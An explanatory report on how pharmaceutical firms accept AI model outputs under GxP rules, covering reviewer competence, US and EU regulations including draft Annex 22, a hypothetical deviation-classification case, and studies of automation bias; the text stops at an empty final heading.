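# Accepting AI-informed decisions in GxP work: reviewer competence, documentation and audit

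## What does it mean to accept an AI-informed decision in GxP work?

GxP refers to the "good practice" rules that govern how companies test, make, distribute and monitor medicines. The x stands for the activity, as in GMP for manufacturing, GCP for clinical trials, GLP for laboratory studies, GDP for distribution, and GVP for pharmacovigilance (collecting and assessing reports of side effects). Companies in all these fields have begun to use machine-learning models to sort images, classify events, extract data from documents or write drafts. Often a reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects the model's output. The result is an AI-informed decision, which a model's output has contributed to but a person is responsible for. How much protection the reviewer provides depends on whether they would notice a wrong output. Outsiders find that hard to judge because a careful check and a careless one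 can leave the same record.

### Procedures, trained people and records

A patient cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work, and the manufacturer can test only a small share of its tablets because testing destroys them. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a public explainer from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, that batch would contain 2,000 defective tablets, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them about nine times in ten.

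GMP therefore controls the work as well as the product. The US regulation, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, requires written procedures for production. Staff must document each step as they perform it, and record and justify any deviation from these procedures. Everyone must have the education, training or experience for their assigned job, and each batch record must identify who performed and who checked every significant step. US law treats a medicine made outside these rules as "adulterated" even if, as the FDA notes, nothing is wrong with the medicine itself.

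The quality unit, which the US rules call the quality control unit, has authority over all this. Under eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, it approves or rejects ingredients, containers, labels and finished products, along with every procedure that affects a product's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also has the authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated.

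The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's GMP guidelines, also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify that each batch complies with GMP and with the product's marketing authorisation before it goes on sale. Because no individual can witness everything behind a batch, the annex lists 21 points that the Qualified Person must secure but may delegate, including that investigations are complete enough to support certification. It allows the Qualified Person to rely on the firm's quality system, provided there is continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". A judgement that a colleague made weeks earlier, with or without a model's help, therefore reaches the Qualified Person as a finished entry in a record.

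### Approving a model and accepting an output

People in the industry use the word "acceptance" for two different acts. The first is acceptance testing, in which a firm runs a model on cases with known answers before using it, and approves it if the results reach thresholds fixed in advance. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft EU guideline on AI in manufacturing, would make an expert in the process responsible for those thresholds and require them to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Acceptance testing measures a model's performance over a whole set of cases, and the firm repeats it when a change to the model or its surroundings requires a new test.

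Reviewers accept outputs case by case, perhaps dozens of times a day. Each time, a reviewer looks at one classification of one event and adopts it under his or her own name. A model that classifies 95 percent of its test cases correctly may pass its acceptance test, but the test report cannot show which future cases it will get wrong. A reviewer can find those errors only by examining each case. Questions of competence, documentation and audit arise mainly with this daily act. "Acceptance" without a qualifier means the recorded act by which an authorised person adopts an output, or the decision based on it, for GxP use. Changing or rejecting the output is an override.

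### Five stages of autonomy

Some AI systems need an acceptance for every output and others for none. The industry commonly describes this difference with a scale from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional association whose GAMP guides cover computerised systems. *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version, which rated systems separately on how far they take control of a process and on how their models are updated. The *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (ISPE, 2025), which is industry guidance and has no legal force, refined the idea into five stages of autonomy. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) summarises the stages and places typical uses on them. The right-hand column below explains what each stage means for acceptance.

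| Stage | What the AI subsystem does | What a person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel to the process; nobody bases decisions on it | Nothing |
| 2 | Supports a decision | Every output, by an active step |
| 3 | Carries out all or part of a process step under user control | The user can correct any output, but the step need not wait for approval |
| 4 | Carries out the step and checks itself against a specified range | Only cases flagged as outside the range |
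| 5 | Carries out the step, and controls and corrects itself | Nothing |

At stage 2, the process waits for the person to sign. Erdmann and colleagues liken this to the four-eyes principle, under which two people look at everything important, with the system replacing one of them. At stage 3, they describe the system as running by itself, with an operator who may interrupt or revise it. If the operator is inattentive, a wrong output can therefore take effect at stage 3 without anyone acting, while stage 2 still requires a signature, which at least puts a name on the record.

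At stage 4, the person sees even less. The system stops and calls an operator when the input lies clearly outside the range of past data or when confidence in the result is low, so no one sees an error made with high confidence on an ordinary-looking case. Stage 1 also carries a risk, even though its outputs have no official role. Erdmann and colleagues warn that operators who see a system's advice for a long time may start to justify decisions with it, which would amount to stage 2 without the record.

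Case intake in pharmacovigilance is an example of a task that can move along the scale. Reports of side effects arrive as journal articles, messages from doctors and documents from clinical trials, and a large language model can extract the facts required for the safety database. Many firms have a person verify each extraction, which is stage 2. Stockton and colleagues consider stage 3 or even stage 4 possible for recurring types of case once a firm has shown that extraction is reliable. They add that oversight has to go beyond checking the extracted data, because the model may have missed a severe adverse event. Since an omission leaves no entry on the screen to check, the reviewer can find it only by going back to the original report.

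Automated vial inspection is at stage 4 in their scheme. Cameras photograph each filled container, and a model separates real defects, such as cracks, particles or a wrong filling level, from optical effects that resemble them. People define the defects beforehand and watch the combined results for signs that the images have drifted from those used in development, rather than accepting the verdict on each vial. This is a recent change, since in 2022 Erdmann and colleagues knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at the fourth or fifth level of control.

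Documents are harder to assign to a stage. Stockton and colleagues assign stage 3 to language models that draft validation documents, the specifications and test scripts with which a firm shows that a computerised system works as intended. A draft package takes minutes instead of weeks, and people then verify and refine it. Erdmann and colleagues had assigned stage 2 to a machine-written report that an operator must approve. For an AI-drafted manufacturing procedure in a US plant, the stage makes little difference, because the regulation requires the quality control unit to review and approve every such procedure, whoever or whatever wrote it. In practice, a procedure is harder to review than a classification, because a classification is a single claim, while one signature on a twenty-page procedure covers hundreds.

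### Nominal acceptance

An acceptance is nominal when someone records it without a review that could find an error. The record then shows a human decision, even though that person would have accepted a wrong output as easily as a right one.

A signature does not show how carefully the signer reviewed a record. eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, the US provision on what a signed electronic record must contain, lists the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. These items establish who took responsibility and when, but not what the signer opened, read or compared. A reviewer can produce a valid signature with the meaning "review" after spending ten minutes with the original report or after clicking within four seconds.

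Besides haste, a reviewer may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it, have no access to the source material, or follow the machine against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Even a diligent review of individual results can miss a pattern across them. A consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, describes a European company whose model assigned risk classes to manufacturing deviations. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the company later sorted several months of results by site, it found that the model had rated every deviation from one site medium or low. The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the model relied on,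 so the model scored them low, including some that deserved the high class.

The column describes one unnamed client and gives no counts, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It does show why the definition depends on what a review can find rather than how hard the reviewer tried. The approvers may have read every report, but they looked at one plausible item at a time and missed an error that was obvious once the company compared the results.

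The share of outputs that reviewers change does not show whether review is effective either. Stockton and colleagues point out that a falling share may mean that the model now fits its task better, or that people have stopped catching its mistakes. The same problem arises outside medicines. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice in assessing the human oversight required by the EU's general AI law, between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources in each setting. A signature under the word "reviewed" is a minimal checklist, so it may be ineffective too.

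### An imagined plant

A hypothetical plant in the EU illustrates the difficulties. It fills an injectable medicine into sterile glass vials and sells it in Europe and the United States. When something departs from a procedure, the operator writes a short report, and a model uses the text to propose one of three classes. "Minor" means that the departure could not plausibly have affected the product, "major" that it could have harmed the product, and "critical" that it could seriously harm a patient. A reviewer from the quality unit sees the report and the proposed class on one screen, accepts or changes the class, and signs electronically. This arrangement is stage 2 because no class takes effect until the reviewer has done this.

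The plant's response to a deviation depends on its class. Staff correct and close a minor deviation within days. They investigate the cause of a major one. For a critical one, the plant also holds the batch, checks other batches that may share the problem, and informs the Qualified Person at once.

One night an operator reports that a glove on the sealed cabinet around the filling line had a small tear, and that the glove was replaced and the line restarted. Similar wording in past reports mostly described routine repairs, so the model's proposed classification is "minor". But the glove is part of the barrier between the operator's hands and the open vials, and bacteria may have got through. The plant's procedure classifies this as a critical deviation. The reviewer still has forty reports to get through and accepts the proposed classification.

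Nobody now holds the batch or asks how long the glove had been torn. US rules require the plant to investigate any unexplained discrepancy thoroughly and to extend the investigation to other batches that may be affected, but staff think this one has been explained. The Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation if the product meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment has found the impact negligible. A deviation closed as minor appears to meet those conditions. The final sterility test uses a small sample, so it will probably miss a handful of contaminated vials. Those vials go to hospitals, where an injection from one of them could cause a serious infection. If the other gloves from the same delivery are weak too, the next batches carry the same risk.

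Accepting a trivial event as critical does far less harm than accepting a critical event as minor. With the first mistake, the plant loses some days and holds back good stock, but the investigation that follows will reveal the reviewer's error. Accepting a critical event as minor cancels that investigation, so the plant may first learn of the torn glove's consequences from a hospital's complaint.

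## What do the rules ask of the person who accepts?

The reviewer who accepted the torn glove as a minor event had several legal duties, and regulators wrote nearly all of them without machine learning in mind. These rules require qualified people to do the work and hold the firm accountable for it, whatever tools those people use. Draft Annex 22 is the first GMP text to deal directly with people who make decisions based on a model's output, but it is not yet binding.

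### The US rules

In the United States, a firm cannot delegate the quality unit's approvals to a machine. Section 211.22 of the US regulation (eCFR) requires the unit to put its responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them. Section 211.192, *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records before a batch leaves the plant. A model may therefore propose a classification or draft a procedure, but a member of the unit has to adopt it. The written procedure should cover that step. If it only tells the reviewer to approve the classification on the screen, the firm will struggle to explain what the approval involved.

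Section 211.25 in the eCFR requires people engaged in manufacturing to have the education, training and experience, "or any combination thereof", to perform their assigned functions. The regulation's definitions include quality control in manufacturing, so the section covers a reviewer in the quality unit. Training must cover "the particular operations that the employee performs" as well as GMP in general, and the GMP training must continue throughout employment.

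The phrase "particular operations" becomes important when a firm introduces a model. A reviewer who used to read a report and choose a class now reads a report with a class already attached and decides whether it is right. The job has changed, though a firm could argue that only the form has, because the reviewer must also know which kinds of report the model tends to get wrong. Experience with deviations does not teach that. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) cites section 211.25 in arguing that a firm should qualify a reviewer for a specific system and task instead of recording that they have completed an AI course. The regulation does not explicitly settle the point, but its text favours Drapeau's reading.

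Section 211.25 also requires an adequate number of qualified staff. A reviewer with forty reports left may be qualified and still have no time to read them properly. Firms often buy a model to save labour. A firm that cuts reviewers to match the expected saving should be able to show that the remaining staff still have time to review properly.

For decades, section 211.68 has required firms to check the input to and output from a computer system for accuracy, with the degree and frequency of checking based on the system's complexity and reliability. The drafters had formulas and stored records in mind, but the principle also applies to AI models. A model that reads free text and sometimes makes mistakes needs more checking than a spreadsheet that multiplies two numbers. The section gives no figures, so the firm has to justify how much and how often it checks.

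For operations such as adding ingredients to a batch, calculating yields and logging equipment cleaning, the regulations normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Section 211.68 allows automated equipment to do the work if one person checks that it performed the operation properly. The operations listed do not include classifying deviations. For master production records, the templates for each product's batch records, section 211.186 requires one person to prepare and sign the document and a second to check it independently and sign. A firm that has a language model write the draft still needs both people. The FDA has begun to enforce the approval duty where firms use AI. Drapeau reports an April 2026 warning letter that cited section 211.22(c) over AI-generated specifications and master records.

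The FDA has no GMP regulation specific to AI. In January 2025 it issued non-binding draft guidance on models that produce evidence for regulatory decisions about medicines. As Drapeau summarises it, the guidance proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use. It concerns confidence in the model more than the competence of the person who reads the output.

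### The EU rules in force

In the EU, a directive obliges manufacturers to follow the principles of GMP, which include having enough competent staff and verifying that their training works. The Commission's GMP guidelines explain how to meet those principles. The guidelines use "should" where the US regulation uses "shall", but inspectors assess plants against them, and a firm that departs from them has to show that its method achieves the same result.

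Chapter 2 of the guidelines, on personnel, says that staff in responsible positions should have written job descriptions and enough authority to carry out their duties. A reviewer of AI outputs therefore needs the power to reject an output without first having to persuade the model's owner. The chapter also says that no individual should have responsibilities so extensive that they put quality at risk, which is the EU counterpart of the US rule on staff numbers. Firms should provide continuing training and periodically assess its practical effectiveness, for which an attendance sheet is not enough. Chapter 2 prescribes no method of assessment, but the obvious measure for this job is whether the reviewer catches wrong outputs.

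Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person who certifies the batch must also know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility. They should be able to prove continuous training in the product type, the production processes, technical advances and changes to GMP. A model that proposes deviation classes is surely a technical advance. The Qualified Person's reliance on the quality system can hardly be "well founded" if they do not know that a model proposes the classes, or have never seen evidence that the reviewers correct it.

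The 2011 version of Annex 11, on computerised systems, is still in force. Its opening principle is that a system replacing a manual operation should not reduce product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. For an AI-informed decision, the fair comparison is between the old process and the model and reviewer together. A good model could weaken quality assurance if reviewers read less carefully once it is in use. Under Annex 11, all personnel should also have appropriate qualifications, defined responsibilities and suitable levels of access. A computerised system for batch release should allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch, and should record who did so.

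### Draft Annex 22 and the people who approve a model

A working group of GMP inspectors from across the EU, based at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), drafted Annex 22 with PIC/S, an association of national inspectorates that keeps its own GMP guide in line with the EU's. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the annex provides for continuous oversight of AI systems, with procedures for human review "when necessary". The draft's clauses show when the inspectors considered human review necessary.

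The scope clause would apply the annex to critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning in use, and generative AI such as large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", though the EMA is reconsidering this exclusion. The deviation model in the imagined plant is probably critical, because the class it proposes influences whether anyone holds the batch. If the plant had built it on a typical large language model, the current draft would rule it out, however good the reviewer.

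Under the draft, when generative AI is used in non-critical work, adequately qualified and trained people should always be responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit the intended use.

Several other clauses concern the people who prepare and approve the model, so they apply more to acceptance testing than to daily review. Clause 2.1 calls for close cooperation between process experts, quality assurance, data scientists, IT staff and consultants, from the choice of algorithm through to operation. All should have adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and an appropriate level of access. This largely repeats the 2011 Annex 11, but it adds data scientists and keeps process experts involved after launch. Clause 3.1 would make a process expert responsible for describing the intended use, including rare variations in the input and any known limitations. If a supplier trained and tested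 the model, the manufacturer would also have to review the model's documentation itself.

Under clause 8.2, whoever approves the test results should also check that the model relies on relevant features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a word in a deviation report, and software can estimate how much each one contributed to a classification. In the case that Pharmaceutical Online described, a model trained at a sterile site underrated deviations at a packaging site. This check might have revealed how heavily the model depended on the word "sterile". The draft places the check in the testing phase and does not require the system to show the features to the person who later accepts each output.

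Under clause 9.2, a model should have a threshold so that it classifies only when suitable, and the firm should consider having it return "undecided" when its confidence score is very low. The threshold would therefore determine which cases reach the reviewer without a suggested answer. It would not have helped with the torn glove if the model had given its answer a high confidence score.

### Operators and "diminished" testing

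Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 deal with the person who makes the daily decision, whom the draft calls the operator. They apply only when a model provides input to the operator's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished".

When both conditions hold, clause 3.3 would have the firm include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use. A process expert must take responsibility for that description before acceptance testing starts. The firm should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should keep records from the process. Someone may also have to check each output consistently, following a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

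The draft does not define "diminished", but the natural baseline is the testing that its other clauses describe. Under those clauses, test data should represent the whole range of inputs, including rare variations, and each subgroup should be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The correct answers should be verified to a very high standard, for instance by several experts who label each case independently.

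That baseline can be unattainable for rare events. Suppose the imagined plant wants to be 95 percent confident that its model misses fewer than 5 percent of critical deviations. A model that missed 5 percent would classify *n* critical cases correctly with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 59. The plant therefore needs 59 known critical deviations and a model that gets every one right. If it has three critical deviations a year, that is about twenty years of records. The plant will be tempted to test on fewer cases and rely on the reviewer for the rest, an arrangement that clauses 3.3 and 10.5 address.

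The Pharmaceutical Online column reads the clauses as a trade, in which a firm may test the model less if it documents and monitors the person's part in the process. Drapeau also reads them as a trade. The column's author thinks the human part is harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The reading fits the draft's wording, but the draft sets no minimum level of testing below which human review cannot compensate, and no minimum performance for the reviewer.

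The draft's most concrete guidance on monitoring is the phrase "like any other manual process". The EU annex on sterile medicines, for example, expects people who inspect filled vials by eye to requalify at least once a year on samples that include known defects. By analogy, a firm would test its reviewers on known wrong outputs. The draft does not specify the method or frequency.

The two conditions also leave an odd gap. If the firm has fully tested a critical model, neither clause applies, even though a person still signs for every output. The firm would still have to meet clause 2.1 and Chapter 2, but the draft would not require it to monitor how consistently that person reviews. Yet reviewers have more reason to stop checking outputs closely when the model is nearly always right. For non-critical generative AI, by contrast, the person's responsibility applies however much testing the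 firm has done. A plant that wants its reviewers to catch errors would be unwise to stop measuring their performance because it has fully tested the model.

### Status of the draft

The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) in its notes of a February meeting with industry. At that time EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text, together with revised versions of Annex 11 and of Chapter 4 on documentation. That target is compatible with publication in early 2027, since the Commission still has to adopt and publish the texts after receiving them.

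The clauses on people could change before then. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), which announced an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July, included questions on what level and form of human-in-the-loop oversight firms would still need if they put technical safeguards around generative AI, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave human oversight and accountability its own session, led by a speaker from the European industry association EFPIA. The drafting group then reviewed the contributions in private.

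Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when the Pharmaceutical Online column appeared. Paris's *GMP Regulations Report 2025* notes that the PIC/S Committee met in Istanbul that week and supported a new expert circle on AI. EU inspectors plan training on the new annex between 2026 and 2028. Until the Commission publishes a final version, an inspector who finds an unqualified reviewer has to rely on Chapter 2, Annex 11 and the directive behind them.

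### Clinical trials and pharmacovigilance

In clinical trials, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires everyone involved in conducting a trial to have suitable education, training and experience for their tasks. The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), includes the same principle. It adds that those responsible for a computerised system should ensure that its users have appropriate training, and should plan a risk-based review of the data and its audit trail. These general provisions apply to all computerised systems, including a model that suggests which patients qualify for a trial. The investigator, the doctor in charge at a trial site, remains responsible for the medical decision. RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* reports that ICH adopted a second annex in 2026, but the annex covers trials that draw on a wider range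 of data sources, such as those run partly in patients' homes.

More specific EU texts are on the way. The EMA's June minutes list a GCP annex on computerised systems, with a mature draft due in late 2026, and separate guidance on AI in clinical development. The target for completing the AI guidance is 2027, after a consultation on a concept paper, according to notes of a June meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The proposed EU Biotech Act would require the agency to write AI guidance for every phase of a medicine's life, from pre-clinical research to monitoring after approval.

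In pharmacovigilance, an EU implementing regulation similarly requires companies to have enough competent, qualified and trained people and to keep records of their training. A person who verifies facts that a model has extracted from a side-effect report therefore needs to be able to recognise adverse events the model missed. The company must also have a named qualified person responsible for its whole pharmacovigilance system.

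The fullest treatment of AI in pharmacovigilance is a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body whose working groups bring regulators and companies together. The report makes human oversight one of its guiding principles and ties the amount of oversight to risk. It has no legal force, but the EMA called it an important foundation for future regulatory guidance. The agency is preparing that guidance as questions and answers, so it can add new cases as they arise, and plans a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027. In May 2026 it surveyed regulators and companies on what the guidance should cover, and in early results they ranked human oversight as the most critical topic. Companies and regulators in this field therefore see the lack of detailed rules for reviewers as a problem, and for now have only general duties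 and a voluntary report to work from.

The rules for laboratory studies and distribution also set general duties. Under the EU's distribution guidelines, for instance, a wholesaler's Responsible Person may delegate duties but not responsibilities. That principle would also prevent a wholesaler from shifting responsibility to an AI model.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development, which cover the evidence that companies produce from early research through manufacturing to safety monitoring. The principles call for expertise in both the technology and its context of use throughout a system's life. They also call for performance assessment of the complete system, including the interaction between people and the AI. This goes further than draft Annex 22, which focuses its tests on the model and considers the operator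 mainly when those tests fall short. But the principles are not binding, and they set no method or threshold for testing people and the AI together.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed provisions on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include few GxP uses. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Those safety laws do not include the laws on making and monitoring medicines, and Annex III does not mention these activities. A model that classifies deviations, screens literature for side effects or drafts procedures is therefore not high-risk on either ground.

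There are exceptions. Diagnostic software in a clinical trial may be a medical device and become high-risk for that reason. Annex III also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a firm that used AI to score how well its reviewers catch errors could find that the scoring tool is high-risk even though the model under review is not. Counting caught errors without AI would avoid this.

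Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In June 2026 the EMA's data steering group asked Commission staff to analyse what the final Omnibus text would mean for medicines.

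Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader. In its original form, which has applied since February 2025, it requires providers and deployers of AI systems in any risk class, including GxP firms, to take measures so that staff who use the systems understand them sufficiently. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to replace this requirement with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. The change matters less in a medicines plant than in an ordinary office, because GMP already requires training for the assigned task, and a reviewer would not learn to recognise a breached sterile barrier from general knowledge of AI.

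The table sets out what each source requires or recommends.

| Source | Legal force | Competence duty | Record duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 21 CFR Part 211 | Binding | Education, training and experience for assigned functions; enough qualified staff | Written procedures for the quality unit; batch records kept at least one year after expiry |
| EU GMP Chapter 2 | Guideline under a binding directive | Qualifications, authority and continuing training, with checks that training works | Job descriptions and training records |
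| EU GMP Annex 16 | Guideline under a binding directive | Qualified Person's detailed knowledge and provable continuous training | Register of batch certifications |
| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Guideline under a binding directive | Appropriate qualifications, responsibilities and access | Identity of people who enter, change or confirm data |
| Draft Annex 22 (July 2025) | None yet | Adequate qualifications for all; monitoring of operators where the firm has reduced model testing | Records of human review under the same condition |
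| ICH E6(R3) | Guideline; the EU Clinical Trials Regulation is binding | Qualification for the task; training in the system | Audit trails and a planned review of them |
| EU pharmacovigilance regulation | Binding | Enough competent, qualified and trained staff | Training plans and records |
| CIOMS report | None | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Recommendations only |
| EMA–FDA principles (January 2026) | None | Expertise in the AI and its context of use | Traceable documentation of data and analytical decisions |
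| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding law; the Omnibus proposal sought to shift the duty to public authorities | AI literacy of staff (original text) | None specific |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028; few GxP uses | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | System logs kept at least six months |

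## How well do qualified people catch wrong AI outputs?

Rules that rely on a competent reviewer assume that this person will usually notice when a model is wrong. Experiments, nearly all in medicine, show that how often reviewers notice depends heavily on the task. Radiologists looking for errors in written reports caught 80 to 90 percent of them. Other radiologists, rating breast images shown with a wrong score, chose the correct rating as little as 20 percent of the time.

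The low figure is an example of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The reviewer who accepted the torn glove as minor made an error of commission. A pharmacovigilance reviewer who checks every fact a model extracted but overlooks a side effect it left out makes an error of omission.

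### Few experiments on GxP reviewers

Researchers have published very little on how many AI errors GxP reviewers catch. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026) lists what reviewers do with reports of side effects, such as checking that they are complete, finding duplicates and setting priorities. Researchers could test reviewers on all of these tasks by seeding errors. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is a plan for a review that will map existing research on AI for another central task, judging whether a medicine caused an event. In manufacturing, most publications are conceptual discussions or summaries of regulations, according to Amin (2026) in *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation*, though Amin's own pilot is an exception.

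Two experiments outside GxP used tasks that resemble GxP work. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, in which 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures. Each made 200 checks, half of them with AI advice that was right 79 percent of the time. The pharmacists looked at the photographs for longer when the advice was wrong. They may have noticed a conflict, but the paper analyses eye movements, not how many errors they caught.

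*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to checking extracted data. It asked 2,784 paid online participants whether an AI had correctly copied greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. The researchers, not an AI, had prepared the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of typing errors and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that didn't fit a definition in the instructions, although the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

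These participants were not professionals, and each type of error appeared in only a few tables. Still, the difference is relevant to pharmacovigilance. A reviewer can find a wrong date by comparing two documents, but must know and apply the definition of "serious" to see that a model has wrongly marked an event as "not serious".

### When a wrong answer is already on the screen

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on wrong AI suggestions, which Dratsch and colleagues carried out in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust,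 and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The task is much like classifying deviations, since the reader sees the evidence and a proposed category on the same screen. However, the table compares wrong suggestions only with correct ones, so part of the gap reflects help from the correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

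People also follow wrong advice when they believe it comes from a human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that, in chest radiography, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

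More recent trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, to receive either sound advice from GPT-4o or advice with deliberate errors. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult the model. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower, although the researchers had meant the errors to be recognisable to a trained doctor.

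In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists, with 13.6 years of experience on average, 20 cases each. The study used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, 25 to 31 percent of the radiologists' answers matched it. When it offered a ranked list of five and the top one was wrong, 63 to 80 percent matched the top one. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, because a case that misleads a model may mislead a person too, but that does not explain the difference between the formats.

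### Reviewing written documents

People do better when their task is to find errors in a text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained seeded errors, such as omissions and confusion of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80.0 percent. These readers knew they were looking for errors and had no proposed verdict to agree with, so their conditions differed from those of a GxP reviewer who has to clear a queue.

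Review can also greatly improve a poor draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Drafts that bad constantly remind a reviewer to pay attention.

Whether an error is caught may depend on who reviews the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited the draft with the invented treatment. Five removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, but a reviewer can find this kind of mistake only by knowing or looking up what happened.

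### When reviewers make good outputs worse

A reviewer can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 classifications, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. If the reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones but wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct ones, the review removes 25 errors and adds 19, leaving 44 errors in the final record instead of 50.

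This helps to explain some disappointing results for people and AI working together. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, summarises research in which adding a human check significantly lowered performance where the AI alone was better than people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which the median score was 76 percent with access to a language model and 74 percent without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access evidently failed to use much good advice.

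These studies mostly count every error equally, which a medicines plant should not do. If the 25 errors removed in the example were critical deviations rated as minor, and the 19 new ones were minor deviations rated as major, the plant would be much safer and would have only a modest number of extra investigations to do. A reviewer who catches the dangerous errors can therefore be worth having even if average accuracy barely changes.

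### Why reviewers miss errors

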